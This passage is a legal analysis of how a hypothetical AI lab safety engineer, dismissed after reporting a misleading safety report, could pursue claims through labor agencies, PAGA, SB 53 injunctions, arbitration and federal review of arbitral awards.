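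The National Labor Relations Board protects employees who act together over their working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. The hypothetical engineer acted alone and complained about a safety report, so the Board would probably not help. The 13 people who signed the 2024 letter on the right to warn come closer to what the Board protects, because they acted together and objected to confidentiality terms that applied to their own jobs. The Board does not protect supervisors and managers, which would exclude many senior people.

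The Board can order reinstatement and back pay but not punitive damages. Its investigators have historically found merit in a third to two-fifths of charges, a far higher share than the Labor Commissioner's, although most charges the Board receives concern ordinary disputes over unions and pay. Cases can take years. SpaceX dismissed several employees in 2022 after they circulated an open letter criticising Elon Musk. The Board's lawyers brought a case in January 2024, and in August 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order freezing it, because SpaceX was likely to show that the Board's structure was unconstitutional.

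The Board also gives employees little protection when they collect evidence. In October 2026 it upheld the dismissal of a challenge to an employer's ban on forwarding work emails and documents to personal accounts, according to the National Law Review's *Top Five Labor Law Developments for October 2026* (2026). The policy still let employees share information about their pay and working conditions, which counted in the employer's favour.

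### Suing on the state's behalf

An employee who sues on the state's behalf for penalties under California's Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA) can include violations against colleagues. But unlike the EEOC in *Waffle House*, the employee signed the arbitration clause, so that decision does not settle whether the PAGA claim must go to arbitration.

In Viking River Cruises v. Moriana (2022), a former sales representative sued over her late final wages and over violations that affected other staff. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the FAA allows an employer to split such a case and send the employee's own part to arbitration. It then read California law as leaving the employee without standing to pursue the rest, so that a court should dismiss it. The California Supreme Court, which has the last word on state law, disagreed in Adolph v. Uber (2023). It held that an employee who suffered at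 least one violation can still pursue penalties for violations against colleagues in court, while an arbitrator decides the employee's own part. The judge may pause the court case during the arbitration, and the employee can still lose the right to pursue it if the arbitrator finds no violation, as happened in Sorokunov.

Some employees have tried to avoid arbitration altogether by suing only on behalf of their colleagues. California appeal courts disagreed about whether the Act permits this, and in 2025 the state's Supreme Court agreed to decide the question.

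PAGA does little for an engineer who was the only one dismissed, because there are no violations against colleagues to keep in court. It is more useful against a company-wide policy, such as a contract term that breaches section 232.5 of the Labor Code, which forbids employers to make staff sign away the right to disclose their working conditions. If a lab had 1,000 California employees under such a term for 26 pay periods, the penalty at the usual $100 per employee per period would be $2.6 million before any reductions. The state would keep 65%, leaving $910 for each employee. Such a claim can still put real pressure on a company. Google agreed in 2023 to pay $27 million to settle a PAGA case over its confidentiality rules.

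### Temporary orders under SB 53

A dismissed employee usually struggles to get a temporary order (an injunction) because a judge wants proof that money paid later would not repair the harm. SB 53 sets an easier test for the safety staff it covers. Under section 1107.1, as FindLaw reproduces it, a judge should issue appropriate relief on a showing that "reasonable cause exists to believe a violation has occurred". The judge must also consider whether the dismissal would deter other covered employees from asserting their rights. The lab can still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct. A similar provision has applied to section 1102.5 claims since 2018, so an engineer outside the safety team can use the same test after reporting a suspected violation of law.

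SB 53 also keeps the order in force while the lab appeals. In California, an appeal normally suspends an injunction that changes the status quo, such as an order to reinstate a dismissed engineer. Without SB 53's exception, a lab could keep the engineer out of the job for the year or more that an appeal may take.

The arbitration clause removes part of this advantage, because the engineer would probably also have to show that an arbitrator's award might come too late. The 39-day gap and an email about a false safety report might well show reasonable cause, but the engineer would find it harder to explain why an award of $1.9 million would come too late.

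One possible answer is that the engineer wants the job back as well as money. If the lab planned to release the model in May 2026 and the arbitrator could not hold a hearing until early 2027, reinstatement would come too late for the engineer to assess the model before its release. No court appears to have ruled on this argument under SB 53. The choice of court would also matter, because federal judges tend to apply their own test for injunctions even to state claims.

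The Labor Commissioner could avoid the difficulty. During an investigation, the Commissioner can ask a court for a temporary order if there is reasonable cause to believe the employer broke the law, and no clause adds a second test. But thousands of complaints are waiting, and the office would have to put the engineer's case ahead of many others to seek an order.

An arbitrator can also grant temporary relief, as one did in an interim award for Meta against Sarah Wynn-Williams. When she challenged the award in court in August 2026, Meta argued that she had accepted arbitration along with a $780,000 payout (Eslinger 2026, *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*).

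### The Meta employees' attempt

The 26 Meta employees who tried to stop their layoffs in July 2026 alleged discrimination under federal and state law and had to meet the ordinary federal standard, not SB 53's easier test. Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* dates their lawsuit to 13 July, nine days before the first dismissals took effect.

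The Meta employees' arbitration agreements allowed them to ask a court for emergency orders, but employers normally use that exception to protect trade secrets or stop former staff from poaching clients, as Wiessner explains in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you*. Barbara Cowan, one of the employees' lawyers, told Judge William Orrick that nobody gets a second chance to bond with a new baby or go through medical treatment. Meta's lawyer replied that the employees would lose the company's subsidy for their health insurance, not the insurance itself, and could recover the cost later.

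When Orrick refused the emergency order on 17 July, the employees' lack of evidence was as much of a problem as irreparable harm. They had nothing to contradict Meta's denial, so he accepted the company's account for the time being. But he ordered Meta to explain how it had selected the four employees whose visas depended on their jobs, according to Manatt.

Miller reported that at the 24 August hearing on a longer-lasting injunction, Orrick said the employees were unlikely to get it because the record did not persuade him that they would probably win. Orrick also said they could ask an arbitrator for the independent audit of the layoffs they wanted.

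A safety engineer would start with better evidence than the Meta employees had, because the warning is in writing and the engineer knows who received it. Under Orrick's reasoning about harm, an engineer on a work visa has the most to gain from an emergency order and should request one before the dismissal takes effect if the company gives any notice.

### The invented engineer's deadlines

Counting from the email of 2 February 2026 and the dismissal on 13 March, these are the last dates for each step:

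| Last date | Step | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June 2026 | Report to the SEC, to keep 2 February as the date of the information for an award | If the email described a securities violation |
| 9 September 2026 | SOX complaint to OSHA | Listed variant |
| 13 September 2026 | Charge with the National Labor Relations Board | If the engineer acted with colleagues |
| 13 March 2027 | Complaint to the Labor Commissioner | Both variants |
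| 13 March 2027 | PAGA notice to the state | If the lab broke the Labor Code |
| 13 March 2028 | Public-policy claim | Both variants |
| 13 March 2029 | Claim for damages under section 1102.5 | Both variants |

The first date comes from an SEC rule that gives employees 120 days after an internal report to report to the agency. An employee who misses it can still submit a tip, but someone else might have reported the same facts by then. The claim for the $10,000 penalty under section 1102.5 probably also expires on 13 March 2027, two years before the claim for damages.

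The SOX filing period runs from the day the employee learns of the decision to dismiss them. If a manager had told the engineer on 6 March that the job would end a week later, the safe deadline would have been 2 September. Filing early also lets the employee sue in federal court sooner. If the engineer had filed on 1 April 2026, they could have sued once 28 September had passed without a final decision, whereas filing on the last day would have meant waiting until March 2027.

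If the arbitration clause resembles OpenAI's, the last two dates in the table also apply to the arbitration demand. An agency complaint may pause those deadlines under California case law, but an engineer who waits for the Labor Commissioner to clear its backlog would risk a $1.9 million claim. By 5 December 2026, the engineer at the listed lab who had filed nothing would have lost the SOX claim, the only claim that the lab could not send to an arbitrator.

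## Bringing the safety claim before an arbitrator

If the court grants the motion to compel arbitration and no agency sues the lab, an arbitrator decides why the lab dismissed the hypothetical engineer. The legal tests and the burden of proof stay the same, but one person decides both the facts and the law.

### Choosing the arbitrator

At OpenAI, the employee and the company try to agree on an arbitrator. If they can't, they strike names from a JAMS list. The chosen arbitrator must disclose any past or present relationship with either side or its lawyers, and must keep doing so throughout the case. California's arbitration statute, where it applies, also requires candidates to list earlier cases involving the same company or law firm, with the winner and the sum awarded. Either side then has 15 days to reject the candidate.

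An arbitrator's history with the employer may affect the outcome. Colvin (2011), in *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration*, examined 3,945 cases that the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a competitor of JAMS, closed between 2003 and 2007. Employees did worse against employers with several cases in the data. That may be only because large companies have better lawyers and settle the claims they expect to lose. Employees also did worse when the same arbitrator had handled more than one case for the employer, which is harder to explain that way.

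Before agreeing to an arbitrator, an engineer can look for patterns in that arbitrator's past cases. Section 1281.96 of the California Code of Civil Procedure requires arbitration providers to publish data on each employment case brought under an employer's standard clause, including the employer, the arbitrator, the result and the amount awarded, and to update it every quarter.

### Obtaining the test results and the messages

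The engineer needs the test results that the lab left out of its safety report, and the messages in which managers discussed the dismissal. The lab may object that the full results are irrelevant, because the engineer has to show only a reasonable belief that the lab was breaking the law. The engineer can answer that results contradicting the published report would show why the belief was reasonable, and why a manager might have wanted to dismiss the engineer for sending the email.

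OpenAI's agreement lets the arbitrator decide whether extra evidence is material, so a narrow request has the best chance of being granted. The engineer could ask for drafts of the safety report, records of the decision to cut the job, and every message sent between 2 February and 13 March 2026 that mentions the engineer.

The limit of three depositions is less severe because the agreement also lets each side subpoena witnesses to the hearing. The engineer could depose the manager, the executive and the personnel officer, then call the person who edited the report to testify at the hearing. The risk is that the engineer would not know that witness's answers in advance.

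Records held outside the company are harder to get. A testing firm that ran the missing tests, for example, would not be a party to the arbitration. In CVS Health v. Vividus (2017), the Ninth Circuit held that the Federal Arbitration Act does not let arbitrators order outsiders to hand over documents before a hearing. The arbitrator could still summon the firm to a hearing and tell it to bring the documents.

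A lab will also say that test data and model details are trade secrets. JAMS has special rules for AI disputes under which experts examine a system in a secure environment, according to *The Case for Keeping AI Disputes Out of Court* (2026), by Goodwin, a law firm that advises companies. OpenAI's agreement uses the JAMS employment rules instead, but the two sides could agree to use that procedure. It might help the engineer as much as the lab, because the lab has less reason to withhold a model if only an expert bound to confidentiality will see it.

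### Proving the reason for the dismissal

A company can try to end the arbitration before any hearing. OpenAI's agreement lets either side ask the arbitrator to dismiss a claim or grant summary judgment (a decision without a hearing because the evidence leaves no factual dispute to resolve), using the federal courts' standards. Those standards favor employers somewhat more than California's do. A federal judge can dismiss a complaint whose allegations are not plausible before the employee has seen the company's files, as Judge Beeler did with Attaullah Baig's first complaint against Meta. The engineer's demand should therefore quote the email, name its recipient and set out the 39 days in detail.

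At the hearing, the engineer would use the timing to show that the email contributed to the dismissal, and the lab would call the executive to explain the cost cuts. The arbitrator would then have to decide whether to believe the executive. JAMS rules do not require strict compliance with the courts' rules of evidence, so the engineer could offer a colleague's second-hand account of what the executive said, and the lab could offer second-hand complaints about the engineer's work.

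### Why the written decision matters

California requires a written award in such cases, which matters because a court that later reviews the award will not hear the witnesses again. If the arbitrator writes only "claim denied", the court cannot tell whether the arbitrator did not believe the engineer or wrongly thought the law does not protect emails to managers.

The reasons may still be brief. In Rain CII Carbon v. ConocoPhillips (2012), the Fifth Circuit held that a "reasoned award" needs more than a bare result but less than full findings of fact and conclusions of law. The engineer should therefore ask the arbitrator, before the hearing ends, to answer three questions separately: whether the law protected the email, whether the email contributed to the dismissal, and whether the lab would have dismissed the engineer anyway. At a listed lab, separate answers would also help a judge decide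 whether the award blocks a SOX claim, as an earlier award blocked Karl Hansen's.

### How often employees win

Colvin found that employees won 21.4% of the 1,213 arbitration cases that reached an award. The Economic Policy Institute's *Comparison of outcomes of employment arbitration and litigation* compares this with win rates of 36.4% at federal trials and 57% at state trials. The median award to a winning employee was $36,500 in arbitration, $176,426 in federal court and $85,560 in state court, all in 2005 dollars.

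Few lawsuits reach a trial, however. Katz, Kochan and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Employment Arbitration and Employment Litigation*, therefore also counted cases that ended on a motion. For 2019 and 2020 they found:

| | AAA arbitration | Federal court |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings or trials | 488 | 414 |
| Employee wins there | 152 (31%) | 164 (40%) |
| Cases the employer won on a motion | 323 | 14,240 |
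| Employee wins among all decided cases | 19% | 1% |
| Median time from filing to decision after a hearing or trial | 14.8 months | 31 months |

Among claims under the same federal statutes, employees won 36% of arbitration hearings and 40% of trials, a difference that could be due to chance. Judges ended far more cases early than arbitrators did.

The 1% makes courts look worse than they are because it leaves out settlements. About 72% of the lawsuits settled, and 8% of all lawsuits filed settled after a judge had refused the employer summary judgment, when an employee has real bargaining power. The study adds this 8% to the 1% and compares the total with arbitration's 19%, but the 19% is a share of only the cases that an arbitrator decided. Since 80% of the arbitrations settled, employees won an award in only about 4% of the arbitrations filed. Neither forum publishes settlement amounts,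 so these figures don't show where employees did better overall. A foundation of the National Academy of Arbitrators, whose members have an interest in the answer, paid for the study.

*Comparative Analysis of Damages in Employment Arbitration and Employment Litigation* (Katz, Maltby and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median award for lost pay in 2023 and 2024 was $54,000 in American Arbitration Association cases and $150,000 in federal court. The researchers found no case in which an arbitrator or a court had awarded less than the lost pay, and concluded that employees take larger claims to court. However, the awards often gave little detail, so the researchers may have missed some shortfalls.

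The gap was wider for damages beyond lost pay. Where the law allowed punitive damages, successful employees received them in 70% of court cases and 12% of arbitrations. The researchers warn against relying on that contrast because it rests on 36 court cases and nine arbitrations. The difference still matters to a safety engineer because California sets no fixed cap on punitive damages for public-policy claims.

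Most of these employees earned much less than an AI engineer. *Should Executives Arbitrate?*, an article by the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder, reports win rates of 22.7% for employees paid under $100,000 and 42.9% for those paid over $250,000. It also cites research finding that employees who negotiated their own contracts did much better than those bound by a standard clause, so an engineer on standard terms may not match the higher figure. Results also vary by industry. In a study of financial industry arbitrations filed between 1991 and 2006, described by the Illinois News Bureau, employees won 51% of discrimination cases and about 64% of the others.

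The American Arbitration Association (AAA) reports that 26% of the 829 employment awards in its data from October 2017 onward gave the employee money. The median was $69,824, but a few large awards raised the average to $290,635. A $1.9 million win would be among those few. The figures aren't broken out for safety whistleblowers, and OpenAI's default arbitration provider is JAMS, not the AAA.

### What stays secret

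Neither the FAA nor California law by itself makes arbitration secret. The American Arbitration Association's *Employment* page promises that the association and its arbitrators will keep cases confidential, but makes no such promise for the parties. JAMS has a similar rule, and its arbitrators can also issue orders protecting trade secrets. Otherwise, an employee's duty to stay silent comes from a settlement or a contract term, such as the ban on disclosing results that a California judge struck out of Meta's agreement.

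The case would most likely settle. According to the American Arbitration Association's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), 77% of the employment cases it closed that year settled before an award. California restricts secrecy about the facts in settlements of harassment and discrimination lawsuits, but not in settlements over AI safety retaliation, so a lab could pay the engineer to stay silent about the missing tests. SB 53, however, forbids the lab from using the settlement to stop a covered employee from reporting the danger to the Attorney General.

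Most lawsuits settle too, but they leave a public file. Outsiders know what Devin Kim alleges against xAI because he filed a complaint in court. If he had started an arbitration, the same allegations would have gone to the company in a private demand. If the hypothetical engineer won, the arbitration provider's quarterly data would show the lab's name and the $1.9 million award, but not that the model had failed two tests, so customers relying on the safety report would have no reason to doubt it. If the two sides had chosen an independent arbitrator without a provider, even the name and amount might not be published.

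### The order against Sarah Wynn-Williams

An arbitrator can also stop someone from speaking, as one did in an interim award for Meta against Sarah Wynn-Williams. Her severance agreement required arbitration and forbade her to disparage the company. Meta filed its emergency request four days before her memoir was published. The arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, held a hearing without her on 11 March 2025 and ruled the next day. According to Insurance Journal (2025), he found that Meta would otherwise suffer "immediate and irreparable loss". Wynn-Williams alleges in a court motion that Meta sent notice of the hearing to an email address it knew she no longer used.

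The order barred her from promoting the book or criticizing Meta and required her to retract earlier critical comments. It did not stop her publisher, Macmillan, which had signed no agreement with Meta. Meta's spokesman said the ruling affirmed that the book was "false and defamatory" (Fortune, 2025). Macmillan replied that the order did not address the book's claims.

Her lawyers' account of the following year shows how much a temporary order can restrict. On 31 March 2025, Gowen refused to lift the order and suggested that it ruled out informal talks with legislators, who might repeat her allegations. She testified to a Senate subcommittee nine days later. Meta is claiming $50,000 for each breach of the severance agreement. In March 2026 it also asked for penalties over her appearances at public events, where she says she discussed only subjects such as AI and internet regulation. The arbitrator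 who had taken over the case acknowledged that the order might raise free speech concerns, but declined to rule on them before the final hearing, which he set for October 2026. In May she sat silent on stage at the Hay Festival, a literary event in Wales, and Meta sought further penalties.

The order had restrained her for nearly 18 months by the time a federal judge rejected her court challenge in September 2026, and there was still no final decision on whether she had broken a valid contract.

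Meta's strongest argument is that she agreed to these terms in return for a payout. A court can enforce such a promise too, but American judges are very reluctant to ban speech before a trial, even when a company says it is false. They would also normally expect better proof that the speaker knew of the hearing. The case concerned a memoir about a social media company, not a warning about an AI model, and an AI lab would more likely rely on a confidentiality agreement. If the engineer signed a severance agreement with an arbitration clause and then described the failed tests to a newspaper, the lab could seek a similar order within days.

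### The case for arbitration

Speed is the best argument for arbitration. The AAA's median time to an award was 16.6 months in 2024, compared with 31.6 months to a federal trial. A dismissed engineer whose specialist knowledge is going out of date has reason to prefer the shorter wait. An award is also hard to overturn, so an engineer who wins may be paid sooner.

Cost matters most to employees with small claims. The American Arbitration Association (2025) caps an employee's administrative fees at $350 and makes the employer pay the arbitrator. In the 2023 study by Katz and colleagues, 38% of employees' wins were for less than $40,000, which is probably too little to interest a lawyer in a lawsuit. Maltby and St. Antoine (2024), who co-wrote that study, argue for reforming arbitration rather than abolishing clauses signed in advance, since fewer than 4% of AAA employment cases began with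 an agreement made after the dispute arose. This argument hardly applies to a $1.9 million claim, which a lawyer would consider taking to court.

Labs have reason to prefer arbitration because it can protect their secrets. Goodwin argues that lawsuits can force an AI company to hand over training data and model designs, and cites an order requiring OpenAI to produce a dataset. But the court kept that dataset under seal, so a judge can protect a secret without hiding the whole dispute. Employers also want to reduce an employee's bargaining power. Clark Hill's *10 Compelling Reasons for Employment Arbitration* (2025), written by a law firm for employers, presents this as an advantage of arbitration, on the grounds that ordinary lawsuits favour the employee.

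### What the engineer's claim is worth

Either forum could award less than the engineer's $1.9 million in lost pay and equity if the engineer finds comparable work. For example, a new job at the same salary after six months would halve the lost pay. The following calculation ignores that possibility, and all its probabilities and costs are invented.

Suppose further damages, such as punitive damages, would add an average of $100,000 to a win in arbitration and $600,000 to a win in court. The engineer's lawyers charge $100,000 if an arbitrator rejects the claim on a motion and $250,000 if it goes through a hearing. In court, they charge $300,000 if a judge rejects the claim on a motion and $600,000 if it goes through a trial. The lab pays these fees if the engineer wins. The engineer is as likely to win at a hearing as at a trial, which the 2023 study suggests is roughly true, but the claim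 is more likely to survive the lab's motions in arbitration than in court.

| | Mixed evidence: arbitration | Mixed evidence: court | Strong evidence: arbitration | Strong evidence: court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving motions | 70% | 40% | 95% | 90% |
| Chance of then winning | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Overall chance of winning | 28% | 16% | 57% | 54% |
| Sum won | $2.0 million | $2.5 million | $2.0 million | $2.5 million |
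| Average winnings | $560,000 | $400,000 | $1,140,000 | $1,350,000 |
| Average legal costs | $135,000 | $324,000 | $100,000 | $246,000 |
| Expected value | $425,000 | $76,000 | $1,040,000 | $1,104,000 |

If the evidence is mixed, the engineer does much better in arbitration, because a judge would probably end a court case before trial. If the evidence is strong, such as a list of job cuts that names only the engineer, going to court is worth $64,000 more, but the money would probably take more than a year longer to arrive.

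The clause makes a larger difference to a settlement. In the strong case, suppose the lab would spend $1 million defending a lawsuit, or $475,000 on an arbitration, including the arbitrator's fees. With the average cost of losing added, including the engineer's legal fees, the lab should expect to pay about $2.67 million in court and $1.76 million in arbitration. A settlement halfway between the lab's expected cost and the engineer's expected value would be about $1.89 million in court and $1.40 million in arbitration. On these assumptions the arbitration clause saves the lab about $490,000, not counting what it would pay to keep the test results out of a public file.

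## Asking a federal court to set the award aside

An arbitrator cannot seize a company's money or punish someone who disobeys an order, so the winner asks a court to confirm the award as a judgment. Under section 9 of the FAA, a federal judge "must grant" that request unless there is a reason under the FAA to vacate, modify or correct the award. An engineer who loses in arbitration has to show one of the few reasons the FAA allows.

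### Four grounds and a three-month deadline

Section 10 of the FAA, in the U.S. Code, allows vacatur on four grounds:

- The winner obtained the award by corruption, fraud or undue means. For example, the lab might have forged the January minutes that listed the engineer's job for elimination.
- The arbitrator was corrupt or evidently partial.
- The arbitrator wrongly refused to postpone the hearing, refused to hear material evidence, or misbehaved in some other way that harmed one side's case.
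- The arbitrator exceeded the powers that the contract granted, or used them so badly that there is no final and definite decision. An arbitrator who ruled on a SOX claim that the contract excludes would go beyond those powers.

The arbitrator's partiality is the ground for setting aside an award most likely to trouble a lab that arbitrates often. In Monster Energy v. City Beverages (2019), the Ninth Circuit set aside a JAMS award because the arbitrator had not disclosed that he part-owned JAMS, which had handled 97 arbitrations for Monster in five years. Adler (2026), in *Four Arbitration Questions that Shouldn't Continue to Be Passed Over*, complains that courts now ask whether the arbitrator disclosed a relationship and seldom whether it could have affected the decision. This focus on disclosure helps an employee who lost in arbitration, because a missing disclosure is easier to prove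 than bias.

A refusal to hear evidence matters only if the evidence was material. If the arbitrator excluded the missing test results because the lab had conceded that the engineer reasonably suspected a violation, the exclusion would not have hurt the engineer's case. The engineer would have a serious argument for setting the award aside if the arbitrator excluded the results and then ruled that the engineer had no reason to suspect a violation.

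Section 11 lets a judge correct an evident miscalculation without reopening the case. If the arbitrator accepted losses of $400,000 in pay and $1.5 million in equity but added them up to $1.09 million, a judge could change the total to $1.9 million. The judge could not change the equity figure because its valuation was doubtful.

The loser must serve notice of the motion on the other side within three months after the arbitrator files or delivers the award. If the engineer received the award on 16 August 2027, the lab or its lawyer would have to receive the notice by 16 November. Filing the motion with the court by then is not enough. The winner has a year to ask the court to confirm the award, and a loser who missed the three-month deadline generally cannot raise the same objections to oppose confirmation. Counsel Stack's *Cameron Walborn v. CVS Albany LLC* reproduces a 2026 ruling in which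 a federal judge confirmed an unopposed award and noted that the deadline for challenging it had passed.

Even if the court sets the award aside, the case seldom goes to trial. The arbitration clause is still valid, so the dispute normally goes to a new arbitration hearing, before the same arbitrator or another. An engineer who proved that the arbitrator was biased would probably get a different one.

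### Why an ordinary legal mistake stands

None of the four grounds covers an arbitrator who misreads the law. In Hall Street v. Mattel (2008, text on FindLaw), two companies tried to add that ground by contract. Hall Street wanted the toy maker Mattel to pay for cleaning up solvent in the well water at a factory site Mattel had rented from it. During the lawsuit, they agreed to arbitrate on terms that required the judge to set aside the award if the arbitrator's legal conclusions were wrong.

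The arbitrator ruled for Mattel because he decided that Oregon's drinking water law, which required testing, protected human health and so was not one of the environmental laws that the lease obliged Mattel to follow. The trial judge thought this was a legal error and set the award aside, and the arbitrator then ruled for Hall Street.

The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the agreement could not give the judge that power under the FAA. Justice David Souter reasoned that sections 10 and 11 concern extreme conduct such as corruption and fraud, and that "must grant" does not let the parties add their own exceptions. He also feared that full appeals would turn arbitration into a mere first step before litigation. Justice John Paul Stevens replied in dissent that Congress had passed the FAA to make courts honour arbitration agreements, and that this one was perfectly reasonable. Stevens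 is more persuasive about the FAA's purpose, but the majority's reading of "must grant" is hard to dispute.

Souter left open whether parties could get wider review under state law, and California's arbitration law offers some. But under the FAA, even an engineer with enough bargaining power to demand an appeal on the law would not get one.

Courts also let an arbitrator's misreading of the contract stand. In Oxford Health v. Sutter (2013), Justice Kagan wrote that the arbitrator's interpretation holds "however good, bad, or ugly", as long as the arbitrator was interpreting the contract at all. Losing parties rarely get an award set aside. Disputing's *Are Arbitrators Above the Law* reports that federal trial judges confirmed 164 of 175 challenged employment awards before Hall Street and 30 of 33 after it. In June 2026 a federal judge in New York confirmed an award that had rejected a Citibank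 employee's discrimination claims without a full hearing, according to Bloomberg Law.

### What is left of manifest disregard

Before Hall Street, most federal appeals courts let judges set aside an award for one kind of legal error, "manifest disregard" of the law. They took this standard from a remark in Wilko v. Swan (1953), where the Supreme Court contrasted it with ordinary mistakes of law. A judge could set aside an award if the arbitrator knew the law and refused to apply it, but not if the arbitrator tried to apply it and failed.

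The exception sometimes helped employees. In Halligan v. Piper Jaffray (1998), arbitrators rejected a salesman's age discrimination claim without giving reasons, despite strong evidence that his managers wanted younger staff. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, set the award aside because the arbitrators must have ignored the law or the evidence.

Hall Street put this in doubt. Souter wrote that "maybe" the phrase "manifest disregard" named a new ground for review and "maybe" it only referred to the grounds in section 10. Two years later, in Stolt-Nielsen v. AnimalFeeds, the Court expressly declined to decide the question, and the appeals courts have disagreed about it. The table below starts with the count in *Manifest Disregard Entirely Disregarded*, made about three years after Hall Street, and adds other rulings.

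| Federal appeals court | Does manifest disregard survive? |
|---|---|
| Ninth (California and other western states) | Yes, as a way of exceeding the arbitrator's powers |
| Second (New York) | Yes, as a "gloss" on section 10 |
| Fourth and Sixth | Yes, in rulings soon after Hall Street |
| Seventh (Illinois, Indiana, Wisconsin) | Only if the award orders someone to break the law |
| Fifth (Texas, Louisiana, Mississippi) | No |
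| Eleventh (Florida, Georgia, Alabama) | No |
| Eighth (Minnesota and nearby states) | At first no, but in 2025 it used the phrase to vacate an award |
| First, Third, Tenth and District of Columbia | No settled position |

The Fifth Circuit has been the most explicit in rejecting manifest disregard of the law as a ground for setting an award aside. According to Bradley's *Manifest Disregard Discarded* (2025), the court refused in April 2025 to treat it even as an example of arbitrators exceeding their powers, calling that "a backdoor" to reviewing the arbitrator's interpretations.

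The Eighth Circuit case arose from a contest in which Mike Lindell, the founder of MyPillow, offered $5 million to anyone who could prove that his data did not come from the 2020 presidential election. Arbitrators awarded the prize to Robert Zeidman. The Eighth Circuit vacated the award because, in its view, the arbitrators had added a requirement about the form of the data that the contest rules did not contain. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The Supreme Court Again Declines to Clarify 'Manifest Disregard' as a Standard* (2026) interprets the ruling as a full embrace of the doctrine. The Supreme Court refused to hear Zeidman's appeal in January 2026.

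Most AI labs that might dismiss a safety engineer are in the Ninth Circuit, where the losing party must show that the arbitrator "understood and correctly stated the law" and then ignored it. An engineer who lost because the arbitrator misunderstood whistleblower law cannot meet this severe test.

New York's version is no easier to meet. The Second Circuit's *Acorda Therapeutics, Inc. v. Alkermes PLC* (2026) concerned a company that had kept paying royalties on an expired patent. Arbitrators held that it had not owed them, but ordered the other side to return only the $16.5 million paid under protest, not another $65 million paid without objection. The court upheld the award because arbitrators need only a "barely colorable justification" and no precedent explicitly required full repayment. Law360's *Justices Pass On Reviewing MS Drug Arbitration Feud* reported later in 2026 that the Supreme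 Court had declined to review that decision too.

### The public-policy exception

A judge may also refuse to enforce an award that would violate public policy. This exception is not in Section 10. The Supreme Court developed it in disputes between unions and employers, where arbitrators interpret a collective agreement.

In W.R. Grace v. Rubber Workers (1983), a company had agreed with the EEOC to protect women's jobs during layoffs, and a court had ordered it to comply. But it had also promised its union that it would lay off longer-serving workers last. The company kept the women and laid off men with more seniority, and an arbitrator awarded the men back pay. The company argued that the award punished it for obeying a court.

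The Supreme Court agreed that obeying court orders is an important public policy, but upheld the award. The arbitrator had made the company pay for breaking one of two incompatible promises it had chosen to make, and had not told it to disobey a court order.

The Court also set the test that judges still use. The policy must be explicit, "well defined and dominant", and a court must find it in laws and legal precedents, not in "general considerations of supposed public interests".

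The lower courts skipped that step in United Paperworkers v. Misco (1987). Isiah Cooper ran a dangerous cutting machine at a paper plant. Police found him in the back of a car in the company's car park with a lit marijuana cigarette in the front ashtray, and the company dismissed him. An arbitrator ordered his reinstatement because the company had not proved that he smoked it. The lower courts refused to enforce the order, citing a public policy against operating dangerous machinery under the influence of drugs.

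The Supreme Court reversed. According to a Justice Department brief, the lower courts had not tried to find the policy in existing laws and precedents. The Court added that they had made their own finding of fact by inferring from the marijuana in the car that Cooper worked while drugged. Judges applying the exception must take the facts as the arbitrator found them.

The policy was easier to identify in Eastern Associated Coal v. Mine Workers (2000). James Smith drove heavy trucks on public roads and twice tested positive for marijuana. Each time, the company tried to dismiss him and an arbitrator put him back to work. The second award suspended him without pay for about three months and required further treatment, further tests, and an undated letter of resignation that would take effect if he tested positive again. The company pointed to a federal statute that required drug testing for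 such drivers.

All nine justices upheld the award. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that a court must treat the arbitrator's decision as if the employer and the union had written it into their contract. The question was therefore whether an agreement to reinstate Smith offended public policy, not whether his drug use did. No law forbade such an agreement. The statute also favoured rehabilitation, and the Transportation Department had left decisions about dismissal to employers and unions.

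Breyer thought that an award could in principle offend public policy without breaking any specific law. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, disagreed, because a gap in a statute may be a compromise that the legislature intended. Breyer's approach leads to much the same results, since he warned judges against finding further policies in a field that lawmakers have regulated in detail.

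That warning would hurt AI employees whom SB 53 leaves out, such as an engineer outside the safety team, who could not easily persuade a judge to find a broader policy of protecting everyone who warns about AI.

### Safety cases in which courts applied it

Courts have mostly considered safety under this exception when an employer objected to taking back someone it accused of carelessness:

- In Iowa Electric v. Local 204 (1987), a machinist at a nuclear plant had someone disable a safety lock so that he could leave early for lunch. The Eighth Circuit refused to enforce his reinstatement because federal nuclear safety rules required the lock.
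- In Stead Motors v. Machinists (1989), a mechanic had failed to tighten the wheels on a customer's car. The Ninth Circuit enforced his reinstatement, because no law stopped a garage from employing him after a suspension.
- In Exxon v. Esso Workers' Union (1997), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, refused to enforce an award much like Smith's. The Supreme Court took up Smith's case partly to resolve that conflict.
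- In Boston Medical Center v. SEIU (2001), decided after Smith's case, the First Circuit enforced the reinstatement of a nurse whom the hospital had dismissed after a baby died in its care.

These rulings could help the engineer keep a favourable award. Suppose an arbitrator found that the engineer had copied confidential test data but still ordered the lab to reinstate the engineer. The lab might argue that reinstatement violates a public policy of protecting trade secrets. After Eastern, it would need a law that forbade it to employ such a person, and no such law exists.

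Whistleblowers who lost in arbitration have had little success in getting federal courts to set the award aside. Dimitrios Biller, a lawyer who had defended Toyota in lawsuits over rollover accidents, left in 2007 with a severance agreement and later accused the company of hiding evidence from accident victims. An arbitrator rejected his claims and ordered him to pay Toyota about $2.6 million for disclosing confidential information. Biller argued that the arbitrator had disregarded the law by not properly addressing his defences, which were based on Toyota's alleged misconduct. The Ninth Circuit upheld the award in 2012 because the arbitrator's written decision had addressed those defences adequately.

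In *Matter of Wallace v Foundation Group LLC* (2026), a New York appeal court applying state arbitration law also left an award in place. An employee who had lost a sex discrimination claim argued that the arbitrator violated public policy by analysing her claims together under one test when they needed separate treatment. No federal court appears to have used the public policy exception to set aside an award against an employee who reported a safety problem.

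### Whether it reaches individual contracts

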